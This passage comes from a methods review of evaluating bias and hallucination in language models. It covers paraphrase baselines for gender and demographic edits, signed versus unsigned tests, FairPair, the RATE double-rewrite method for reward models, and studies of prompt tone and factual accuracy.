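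Yang and colleagues repeated the tests on Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, adding paraphrases meant to match each edit in size. Four edits, three questions, five measures and two models gave 120 tests. Only five were significant after a Bonferroni correction within each group of 12, and all five concerned the effect of colourful language on the 8B model. On the question about managing at home, this edit changed the answer 17 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did. The paraphrases for colourful language were often too small, but half of them reached at least 97% of their target size, so the mismatch is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

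Swapping or removing the patient's gender changed answers about as often as paraphrasing did, with differences ranging from −2 to +1 percentage points depending on the model and question. None of the tests for gender was significant.

The choice of comparison greatly affected the results for style. In a second set of tests, the researchers replaced the paraphrase with a fixed opening sentence about a family member coming to the appointment. Compared with this much smaller edit, colourful language appeared to change an extra 26% of answers about managing at home on the 8B model and 10% on the 70B model. Compared with the paraphrases, the figures were 17% and 2%.

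These results undermine the claim that the models are especially sensitive to gender, but they do not show whether clinicians are less sensitive, because no clinician read the paraphrases. With only 100 texts, a comparison of flip rates would also usually miss a gender effect that doubled the rate from 5% to 10%. If the gender swap and the paraphrase each change about 5% of answers independently, the observed difference has to exceed roughly 8 points to pass the corrected threshold. The JSD results are better evidence because JSD is a more sensitive measure, and they show no effect of gender either.

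### Running the same prompt again

Models that choose their words partly at random can give different answers to the same prompt. *Instability Floors* (2026) measured this for clinical decisions by running each prompt more than once. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) reports that the decision changed in 2.5% to 23.7% of repeated runs, depending on which of six models was used. If a gender swap changed 10% of decisions, that would therefore be remarkable for some models but below the usual noise for others.

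An earlier method, FairPair, allows for this randomness directly. Dwivedi-Yu, Dwivedi and Schick (2024), in *FAIRPAIR*, gave models pairs of prompts such as "John is a man working as a doctor" and the same sentence about Jane, and sampled many continuations of each. They then changed John to Jane in the first set, so that both sets described a woman and the names themselves could not affect the comparison. The score is

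*F* = *B*² / (*V*₁ × *V*₂)

where *B* is the average difference between a continuation from one set and a continuation from the other, and *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the average differences within each set. A score of 1 means that changing the name makes no more difference than running the same prompt again. Six models from GPT-2 to InstructGPT scored between 1.00 and 1.09, with the highest score for the sentiment of InstructGPT's continuations.

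FairPair separates the effect of the edit from random sampling, but it does not separate the effect of gender from other effects of changing the name. Replacing John with another man's name might also produce a score above 1.

Yang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each MedPerturb prompt and tested whether each edit changed the answers more than repeated sampling did. The edit did so in 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, including the gender swap for two of the three questions on the 70B model. Only two of those 14 were also significant on any measure when compared with the paraphrase. Much of the change beyond random sampling may therefore reflect general sensitivity to wording. However, the two tests use different statistics, and the researchers do not claim that the change of baseline explains all 12 results that lost significance.

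### Professors and nurses

The same method did find an effect of gender on guesses about people's occupations. Yang and colleagues took 4,472 biographies from the Bias-in-Bios dataset, split equally among male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. They asked Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B whether each person was a professor or a nurse. They then repeated the question with the person's gender swapped, and separately with a paraphrase that changed the text by the same amount.

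This time they also measured the direction of the change. If *p* is the probability of "professor", the log-odds are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which are positive when the model favours professor and negative when it favours nurse. The *signed regression* is

Δ = β × *d* + ε

where Δ is the log-odds after the gender swap minus the log-odds after the paraphrase, *d* is +1 if the swap turned a man into a woman and −1 if it turned a woman into a man, and ε is the remaining variation. A negative β means that the model is less inclined to call someone a professor if the biography describes a woman.

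The estimate was −0.49 for Qwen3-32B and −0.52 for Qwen3-8B, far beyond what chance would produce. A change of −0.49 in log-odds would lower a probability of 50% to 38%. But the models were almost certain about most biographies, and their log-odds typically varied by 15 to 20 between people. The swap therefore seldom changed the answer, and Qwen3-32B's flip rate was only 0.7 percentage points higher for the swap than for the paraphrase. An evaluator who looked only at flip rates might have dismissed the effect.

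Using swaps in both directions also removes some side effects. Suppose any gender swap raises the log-odds of "professor" by 0.2 because it alters the text, and describing someone as a woman instead of a man lowers them by 0.5. The log-odds then change by −0.3 when a man is changed to a woman and by +0.7 when a woman is changed to a man. With equal numbers of each, β is −0.5, so the 0.2 cancels out. A side effect that occurs in only one direction would remain. For example, if a swap produced the unusual phrase "male nurse" but no equally unusual phrase about women, the regression would count the model's response to that phrase as part of the gender effect.

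There were about 45 times as many biographies as medical texts, so the biography tests could detect a much smaller effect. The contrast with the medical results therefore does not mean that gender matters for occupations but not for medical advice. When the researchers repeated the analysis on a separate set of 1,724 biographies, the regression gave almost the same estimates, but the excess flip rate for Qwen3-8B was no longer significant.

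### A consistent shift can look like noise

*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) presented DiscrimEval, a set of 70 decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, in which "yes" is always the favourable answer. Its discrimination score is the average difference in the log-odds of "yes" between a given person and a 60-year-old white man. Claude 2.0 tended to favour women, non-binary people and non-white people, and to disfavour people over 60.

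Yang and colleagues ran the same decisions on Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, making 14 comparisons by gender, race and age. The average shifts on the 70B model were similar in direction to those in Claude and reached +1.00 for Black people, enough to raise a probability from 50% to 73%. But none of the 14 comparisons produced significantly more change than an equal-size paraphrase on either model. They conclude that the effect of changing demographics cannot be statistically distinguished from the effect of rewording, but note that they did not test Claude.

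That conclusion applies only to the size of the changes, because all the tests were unsigned. Suppose a model is undecided about all 70 cases. Describing the applicant as Black raises the log-odds of "yes" by 1 in every case, while a paraphrase raises them by 1 in 35 cases and lowers them by 1 in the other 35. The JSD is the same for every change, so an unsigned test finds no difference between the edit and the paraphrase. But the edit shifts the model's answers in favour of Black applicants in every case, while the paraphrase has no average effect.

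The researchers did not use the signed regression here because each comparison has a single reference person, so the swaps do not run in both directions. One could still run a simpler signed test by subtracting the paraphrase's change in log-odds from the demographic edit's change in each case, then testing whether the average difference is zero. An average shift of 1.00 makes this worth doing. The result would depend on how much the changes vary between cases, which the published averages do not show.

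Signed tests on other models have found systematic effects. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, adapted 65 of these decisions and compared each with a version that omitted race and gender. Knowing the person's race and gender significantly improved predictions of both GPT-4.1's and Qwen2.5-7B's answers. The study has no paraphrase baseline, but random instability would be unlikely to favour the same groups across 65 decisions.

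Tamkin and colleagues had dealt with wording differently, by rewriting the decisions in six styles, including a formal list and an emotional appeal. The direction of the effects stayed largely the same, though emotional wording made them larger and the formal list made them smaller. When they replaced explicit statements of race and gender with names, the effects became much smaller, and the one for Black people was no longer significant. The direction of the original finding was therefore fairly robust, but its size depended on how the prompt conveyed the person's identity, as one would expect of a compound treatment.

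### Signed and unsigned tests of hallucination

A researcher studying hallucination usually wants to know whether a stereotype adds more errors than it removes. Suppose an evaluator gives a model 1,000 prompts, the same prompts with a stereotype inserted, and paraphrases that change the prompts by the same amount. The table shows four possible outcomes. "Added" means that the original answer was sound and the new one contains a hallucination, and "removed" means the reverse.

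| Case | Stereotype: added, removed | Paraphrase: added, removed | Flip rates | Net change in hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instability only | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 10% and 10% | 0 and 0 points |
| Stereotype causes errors | 75, 25 | 50, 50 | 10% and 10% | +5 and 0 points |
| Stereotype makes answers less stable | 90, 90 | 50, 50 | 18% and 10% | 0 and 0 points |
| Any rewording causes errors | 75, 25 | 75, 25 | 10% and 10% | +5 and +5 points |

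Here a flip means a change in whether the answer contains a hallucination. Without the paraphrase, an evaluator might take the 10% flip rate in the first case as evidence that the stereotype matters. The paraphrase corrects this because its flip rate is equal to the stereotype's. But the two rates are also equal in the second case, where the stereotype adds 50 more hallucinations than it removes, and they differ in the third, where the total number of hallucinations stays the same.

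A signed paired test such as McNemar's handles the first three cases well. Random instability adds errors in some prompts and removes them in others, so it makes the estimate less precise without systematically raising or lowering it. But in the fourth case, an evaluator relying on the test would wrongly attribute 5 points to the stereotype, although rewording alone produces the same increase. The evaluator can detect this by subtracting the paraphrase's net change from the stereotype's.

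Rewording can have a consistent effect of this kind. Yang and colleagues repeated an older test of whether GPT-2 Large would deny pain treatment to patients of different races and genders. After correction, 5 of 28 comparisons between groups showed a significant difference in the average probability of denial, but so did 18 of 28 comparisons between a text and its paraphrase. Since these tests were signed, the rewording must have pushed many of the probabilities in the same direction, rather than only making them less stable. If a language model has rewritten only one version of a prompt, the evaluator may mistake the effects of rewriting for those of the intended change. Rewriting both versions is another way to address this.

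The two kinds of test therefore need different safeguards. An unsigned test needs a baseline for how much the output ordinarily varies, measured with paraphrases that change the prompt as much as the gender edit does, and preferably with repeated runs as well. A signed test needs protection against side effects that consistently favour one version, such as an awkward phrase, a change of tone or a particular order of mention.

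Zhang and colleagues used a signed test on the Bias Intervention Dataset, so random instability cannot explain why their models made more errors on anti-stereotype stories. A more serious doubt is whether the order in which the stories mention the attributes affects the error rate. A paraphrase would not address this, since paraphrases usually keep that order. A better control would give the two neighbours unremarkable attributes, such as wavy hair and a bicycle, and swap them in the same way. If this changed the error rate as much as swapping wavy hair and PTSD, the effect would come from the position of the words rather than the stereotype.

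The right comparison edit also depends on what counts as an error. Paraphrasing a biography of a French athlete would hardly ever make a model call him Japanese, so almost any of Ladhak and colleagues' name swaps would cause this error more often. Swapping one French name for another is a better control, as long as the evaluator counts every wrong nationality.

Measures such as JSD are hard to apply to summaries and other free text because they require probabilities for a fixed set of answers, which many commercial models do not provide. An evaluator can instead sample several answers to each version and compare the hallucination rates. Raters should check each answer against the version the model received. If a paraphrase accidentally changes a fact, an answer that follows the paraphrase is faithful even though it contradicts the original.

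### How much a null result rules out

Yang and colleagues point out that no rewording of a medical text is certain to preserve its meaning. It can change how reliable a patient sounds or which diagnosis seems likely. Such a paraphrase changes answers because the meaning has changed, which raises the baseline and makes a real effect of gender harder to detect. For this reason, and because the medical datasets are small, they interpret their null results as a failure to distinguish the gender edit from a paraphrase, not as proof that gender has no effect.

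A null result is more useful if the evaluator also works out how large an effect the data still allow. Young and Matthews did this for decisions about pain treatment. They compared patients of different races and sexes on the same case and with the same random seed, which controls the model's random choices. In their larger study, which covered 17 models in 24 configurations, none of 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction. They also tested whether the differences were small enough to disregard. Every difference in rated pain was within one point on a scale from 0 to 10, and 237 of the 238 differences on cases written by clinicians were within a quarter of a point. Their data on opioids were much less conclusive. In the smaller of their two studies, they could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often models recommended opioids.

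The number of prompts largely determines how large an effect a null result can rule out. Suppose an edit adds hallucinations in 5% of pairs and removes them in another 5%. With 100 independent pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the net change runs from about −6 to +6 percentage points, so the stereotype could still cause a substantial increase. With 1,000 pairs, it runs from about −2 to +2 points. *Instability Floors* suggests planning for at least 25 pairs in which the two outcomes differ, which would take about 250 prompts in this example. That is enough for a paired test, but the interval would still extend almost 4 points on either side of zero.

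## Rewriting twice to isolate the effect of sentiment

A program can change a patient's gender in a text by replacing a few words, but sentiment is spread over the whole text. To turn a hostile film review into an enthusiastic one, an editor has to change adjectives, jokes and whole clauses. A language model can do this, but it usually makes other changes too, such as correcting typos. In *RATE*, Reber and colleagues have the model rewrite the text a second time, back to its original sentiment. They cancel out the side changes by comparing the two rewritten versions.

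Rewriting twice was designed for reward models, which score answers to prompts. Developers use the scores to train chatbots and to choose the best of several answers, so they need to know whether a reward model favours a positive tone or the tidier writing that accompanies it. Similarly, if stereotyped prompts tend to be negative, someone evaluating hallucination needs to know how many of the errors come from the negative tone.

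### Three estimates of the same effect

The naive estimate is the average score of the positive texts minus the average score of the negative ones, with no rewriting. It therefore includes the effect of anything else that differs between the two groups.

The other two estimates use rewritten texts. Let *R*(*y*) be the score of a text *y*, and let pos(*y*) and neg(*y*) be versions of *y* that a language model has rewritten to be positive and negative, respectively. The evaluator calculates one difference for each original text and averages the differences.

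| Estimate | If the original is positive | If the original is negative |
|---|---|---|
| Single rewrite | *R*(*y*) − *R*(neg(*y*)) | *R*(pos(*y*)) − *R*(*y*) |
| Double rewrite | *R*(pos(neg(*y*))) − *R*(neg(*y*)) | *R*(pos(*y*)) − *R*(neg(pos(*y*))) |

Suppose sentiment has no effect on the score, and 80 of 100 originals are positive. All the originals contain typos and score 1.0. The rewriting model corrects the typos, which adds 0.3, so every text scores 1.3 after either one or two rewrites.

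The single-rewrite difference is 1.0 − 1.3 = −0.3 for a positive original and 1.3 − 1.0 = +0.3 for a negative one. The average is 0.8 × (−0.3) + 0.2 × 0.3 = −0.18, so positive sentiment appears to lower the score. The double-rewrite difference is 1.3 − 1.3 = 0 for every text, which is correct.

The naive estimate is also correct in this example, because typos are equally common in positive and negative originals. The next table shows a case where only one group has typos.

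| Originals with typos | Naive | Single rewrite | Double rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | −0.18 | 0 |
| Positive ones only | −0.30 | −0.24 | 0 |
| Negative ones only | +0.30 | +0.06 | 0 |

If half the originals were positive, the single-rewrite errors in the first row would cancel out. But Reber and colleagues also estimate the effect separately for texts that have the property and texts that lack it, since the effect can differ between them. Those separate estimates would still be wrong by 0.3 in opposite directions.

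### When the side changes do not cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that the double-rewrite estimate is correct on average if two assumptions hold. They stress that the proof shows only that the method can work.

The double-rewrite method assumes that the side changes are the same in both directions. They may not be if, for example, the model adds helpful detail when it makes a text positive but not when it makes one negative. Suppose the side changes add 0.3 to the score in the positive direction and 0.1 in the negative direction. The double-rewrite estimate compares texts made positive with texts made negative, so it is too high by 0.2 whatever the mix of originals. If 80% of the originals are positive, the error in the single-rewrite estimate is 0.8 × (−0.1) + 0.2 × 0.3 = −0.02, so in this case the single-rewrite estimate is closer to the truth.

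The proof also assumes that the side changes in the first and second rewrites come from the same distribution. This is reasonable for typos, which the model can correct only once, but less so if each rewrite makes the text a little more formal. If every rewrite adds 0.1, the double-rewrite difference is +0.1 for positive originals and −0.1 for negative ones, which averages 0.06. An evaluator could detect this drift by rewriting a third time and comparing the result with the first rewrite, which should have the same sentiment.

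The other assumption is additivity, which means that the side changes add the same amount to the score of a positive text as to that of a negative one. Suppose positive sentiment adds 0.5 to the score of a sloppy text but only 0.2 to that of a polished one. If the rewriting model polishes everything, the double-rewrite estimate is 0.2, even if all the originals are sloppy. However, if sentiment does not affect the score of any text and the side changes do not depend on direction, the estimate is still zero on average, even if additivity fails.

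### Testing RATE on reward models

Reber and colleagues tested the method on a property whose true effect they knew. Whether an IMDB film review starts with a vowel should not matter to a reward model. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. GPT-4o then rewrote the reviews to start with a vowel or a consonant, and the reward model FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 scored them.

One review with typos, which began "It wsa great", scored −7.6. It scored −5.6 when rewritten to start with "Great", and still scored −5.6 when GPT-4o restored "It was". The single-rewrite difference for this review is −2.0, even though starting with a vowel made no difference to the score. As Reber and colleagues added more typos, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

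In another test, they used a DistilBERT sentiment classifier as the scorer and estimated the effect of a review's length, which should also be close to zero. They drew 11 samples of about 9,150 IMDB reviews each, in which the share of positive reviews that were long rose from 50% to 100%. The naive estimate changed greatly across the samples. Both rewriting estimates were near zero, but the single-rewrite one drifted downwards as the correlation increased. A third test used 5,148 answers from the HelpSteer dataset and the reward model ArmoRM. As helpful answers became more likely to be complex, the naive estimate of the effect of helpfulness increased, while the rewriting estimates remained nearly constant.

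Reber and colleagues recommend varying a correlation in this way to check whether the side changes cancel. This check detects confounding in the originals well, but it would miss an error that depends on the direction of rewriting, such as the constant 0.2 in the example above. Only a test with a known answer, like the one with vowels, can reveal that kind of error, and a method that passes the vowel test could still fail for sentiment.

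Reber and colleagues then compared the naive and double-rewrite estimates for three widely used reward models, on data that included film reviews, HelpSteer and ELI5 (a collection of answers to everyday questions). The naive estimates were much larger for length, complexity and helpfulness, but smaller for sentiment. They suggest that reward models' well-known preference for long answers may mostly be an artefact of naive comparisons. For sentiment, other differences between the texts had hidden part of the effect.

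Rewriting a text to change its sentiment can also fail. One text in a collection of chatbot conversations included a question about whether the user wanted folded clothes to be "always the same size" or "perfectly square". Two rewrites changed these options to "annoyingly the same size" and "frustratingly square". The original question had no clear sentiment to reverse, so the model added one. Reber and colleagues looked for such cases by reading samples, and acknowledge that judging a rewrite's quality is subjective.

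### Tone and factual errors

Few experiments have changed only the tone of a prompt and counted factual errors. Most attempts add an emotional or rude phrase to a question and compare the answers with those to the plain question, so they cannot separate the effect of tone from the effect of added text.

A more serious problem with *Prompt Sentiment*, which reported lower factual accuracy for negative prompts, is that changing a prompt's sentiment can also add a presupposition. One of its neutral prompts asks the model to discuss economic policies in 2024, while the negative version asks why the policies are failing. An answer to the negative version could be less accurate because it accepts the premise that they are failing. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) found evidence of this effect in Minerva-7B, an Italian language model, by presenting the same falsehoods in different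 ways. Eighteen falsehoods misled the model when a question took them for granted but not when they appeared in a leading question, and only one did the reverse.

In *Prompt Sentiment*, answers to negative prompts were also 17.6% shorter than answers to neutral ones. They probably contained fewer claims, which makes the loss of accuracy harder to interpret.

The broadest controlled test is EmoFact, by Shi and colleagues. They added a sad, angry, happy or desperate message before or after each of 1,664 questions from ten datasets, leaving the question itself unchanged. On TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, accuracy fell from 69% to 65% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 49% to 45% for a DeepSeek-R1 model of similar size. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, accuracy hardly changed for Llama and rose by 2 points for DeepSeek. Both models scored higher for honesty on a test of whether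 they contradict their own beliefs under pressure.

The largest drop was in Llama's medical reasoning, from 43% to 29%. But Llama sometimes referred the user to crisis support instead of answering, which counts as a wrong answer without being a hallucination. Each dataset contributed only 100 to 200 questions, and the study had no emotionally neutral message of the same length for comparison. The results suggest that emotional wording slightly reduces factual recall in these models, though the added text could be partly responsible.

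Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, also added emotional statements to factual questions. Models they had trained to be warmer made 6.8 percentage points more errors than the original models on plain questions, and 11.9 points more when the user expressed sadness. Anger and happiness did not significantly change the gap. The wider gap with sadness does not show how sadness affects an ordinary model, because the gap could widen even if the original model's accuracy improved.

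Experiments on politeness give mixed results. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2026) added phrases in six different tones to the start of 570 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and used the plain questions as the neutral version. The table shows average accuracy over ten runs for five of the seven conditions.

| Model | Neutral | Polite | Very rude | Threatening | Flattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
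| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 81.0% | 81.2% | 79.3% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4% | 89.9% | 90.0% | 90.7% | 89.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9% | 73.0% | 67.0% | 64.2% | 60.5% |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.4% | 81.1% | 78.0% | 71.2% | 78.1% |

Threats lowered GPT-5-nano's accuracy by 11 points but slightly raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Comparing the polite version with the very rude one is fairer than comparing either with the neutral one, because both contain an added phrase. Accuracy on the polite and very rude versions differs by at most 0.2 points for the first two models, but by 6 points for Flash Lite and about 3 for GPT-5-nano.

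For every model except Flash Lite, the significance tests compare repeated runs on the same 570 questions, so they show that tone affected accuracy on those questions but not that it would on others. Gemini 2.5 Flash's 1.3-point difference amounts to seven or eight questions. For Flash Lite, Dobariya and Kumar used McNemar's test on individual questions, and the losses from flattery, threats and very rude phrases remained significant after correction.

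*Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout on 1,446 questions in six subjects. Very rude phrases significantly reduced accuracy for GPT and Llama in some humanities subjects, but the effects mostly lost significance when the researchers pooled results across subjects. A wrong choice in a multiple-choice test is only a rough substitute for a hallucination, because the model cannot decline to answer or add details of its own.

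Two papers on models that process images count hallucinations directly. *Tone Matters* (2026) used five levels of increasingly forceful prompts and found that hallucination did not rise steadily with force and that the pattern differed between three models. At the highest level, fabrications remained severe in two Qwen models but became less severe in MiniCPM-V 2.6. *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) keeps the image fixed and describes tone as the only variable. However, its stronger prompts also press the model to commit to an answer, and with the strongest, the model cannot both obey the instruction and describe the image accurately. This is closer to changing the instructions than changing the sentiment.

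Confidence is also hard to vary on its own. *Phare* (2025) includes templates that present the same claim to a model in an unsure, confident or very confident tone. Some of the very confident versions also say that a clever teacher or research scientists support the claim, so they add a reason to accept it as well as changing the tone. *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly* (Bardol, 2025) found that the tone of a prompt changes the sentiment of the answer, but did not count factual errors.

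These experiments make it plausible that tone affects accuracy in some models, but they do not establish that negative sentiment generally causes hallucination. Even a modest effect could distort a study of stereotypes. If 80% of stereotyped prompts and 20% of others are negative, as in the earlier example, a 4-point loss like the one on TriviaQA would create a false gap of 2.4 points. The scores from the Bias Intervention Dataset imply effects of about that size, although its stories keep most of the wording fixed.

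### Two faults measured side by side

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) found that models changed the sentiment of the source in 26.42% of cases and hallucinated on 60.33% of questions about events after their training data ended. Both faults were therefore common in the models tested, but these rates don't show that one leads to the other.

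Alessa and colleagues measured sentiment in summaries of product reviews and news interviews, and hallucination in a separate task in which models judged whether news items were true, so no output could have both faults. Even if both rates came from the same outputs, they would not be enough to work out how often the faults occurred together. The overlap could be anything from 0% to 26.42% of the outputs, and would be about 16% if the faults were unrelated.

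The two averages do not even cover the same models. The sentiment figure matches the average over six models and two datasets, including results for Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 27B that Alessa and colleagues added in response to a reviewer. The hallucination figure matches the average share of true recent news items that three models rejected as false, according to the detailed results in the preprint, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*

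| Model | Sentiment changed in summaries | True recent news rejected | True older news rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 18% | 25% | 26% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19% | 65% | 52% |
| Phi-3-mini | 30% | 91% | 86% |

The sentiment column averages the two datasets. The models that changed the sentiment more often also rejected more true news, but a correlation across three models could easily come from differences in their general ability. The two Llama models also differ by 40 points in rejected news, although they changed the sentiment about equally often.

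Phi-3-mini rejected 98% of the false recent items and 91% of the true ones, so it answered "false" to almost everything. On average, the models rejected 55% of true older news, not much less than the 60% of true recent news they rejected. Much of what the study counts as hallucination therefore reflects a tendency to say "false" rather than making things up about unfamiliar events.

The sentiment measure has a similar weakness. GPT-4o-mini labelled each text as positive, neutral or negative, but a reviewer objected that many texts mix praise and criticism. In one example, a customer likes a tablet's apps but returns it because of its small storage. The label changed from neutral to negative, although the summary mentions both the apps and the return. If a summary does distort the customer's opinion, the change of sentiment is a faithfulness hallucination, not a possible cause of one.

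### Adapting the method to hallucination

An evaluator could test whether sentiment causes hallucination by applying RATE to the prompt instead of the answer. The model being tested would answer both rewritten versions of each prompt, and raters would check the answers. No published study appears to have done this, and it would require several changes to RATE.

The outcome would be 1 if an answer contains a hallucination and 0 if not, rather than a score. The calculation still works, since the average difference is a difference in hallucination rates. Sampling several answers to each version would make the estimate more precise. But additivity is less plausible for rates because they cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%.

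Suppose negative wording doubles the odds of a hallucination. On the original prompts, which contain typos, it raises the rate from 20% to 33%, or 13 points. If correcting the typos cuts the odds to a fifth, the rates on the rewritten prompts are 4.8% and 9.1%. RATE would give a difference of 4.3 points, a third of the effect on the original prompts. The evaluator should present this result as an effect on corrected prompts, or instruct the rewriting model to keep the typos.

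Both versions must also contain the facts needed to answer the question. Reber and colleagues did not have to ensure this, because a reward model can score any review. When GPT-4o changed "the worst movie" to "the best movie", it reversed the reviewer's verdict along with the sentiment. That would change the correct answer to a question about the reviewer's opinion, but not to one about the film's director.

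A safer approach is to list the necessary facts first and check every rewrite against the list. De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026) did something similar in *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*. They had Llama 3.1 8B restate 191,817 factual claims in five ways, one of them emotional, without changing what the claims asserted. A second model checked the restatements and passed about 92% of them.

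That may not be strict enough for a study of hallucination. One of their sample claims is that the guitarist Stevie Ray Vaughan was born in Dallas, Texas. The emotional version calls Texas the birthplace of "the legendary blues guitarist" and leaves out Dallas. A model asked for his city of birth would have to rely on memory, and the text would not support even a correct answer. *VoirDire* (2026), which uses rewrites to calibrate models that grade answers, likewise warns that a rewrite can pass checks and still alter relevant content.

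Rewriting twice increases this risk. If 92% of rewrites preserve the facts and failures are independent, only about 85% of prompts will have two versions with the facts intact. A fact lost in the first rewrite will probably be missing from both versions, which raises both error rates without favouring either. A fact lost in the second affects only one version, and can bias the estimate if most of the originals have the same sentiment. Discarding every pair with a missing fact avoids this bias, but the evaluator should report how many pairs were discarded in each direction, because the remaining prompts may not be typical.

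The evaluator can have the model rewrite only the passage that accompanies the question. The question should stay the same because rewriting it could add a false premise and because rewriting models handle questions badly. Until Reber and colleagues told it not to, GPT-4o often answered questions instead of rewriting them. A paraphrase of equal size would still help measure how much any rewording changes the answers, but it would not remove the side changes that accompany a change of sentiment.

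The same procedure could in principle be used for stereotypes, but side changes would be more likely to depend on the direction of the rewrite. A model asked to make a story contradict a stereotype may explain the unexpected behaviour, for example by adding that the neighbour with PTSD trained as a nurse. It would be less likely to explain behaviour that fits the stereotype. Such explanations would then appear mainly in the anti-stereotype versions, and rewriting twice would not remove their effect from the estimate.
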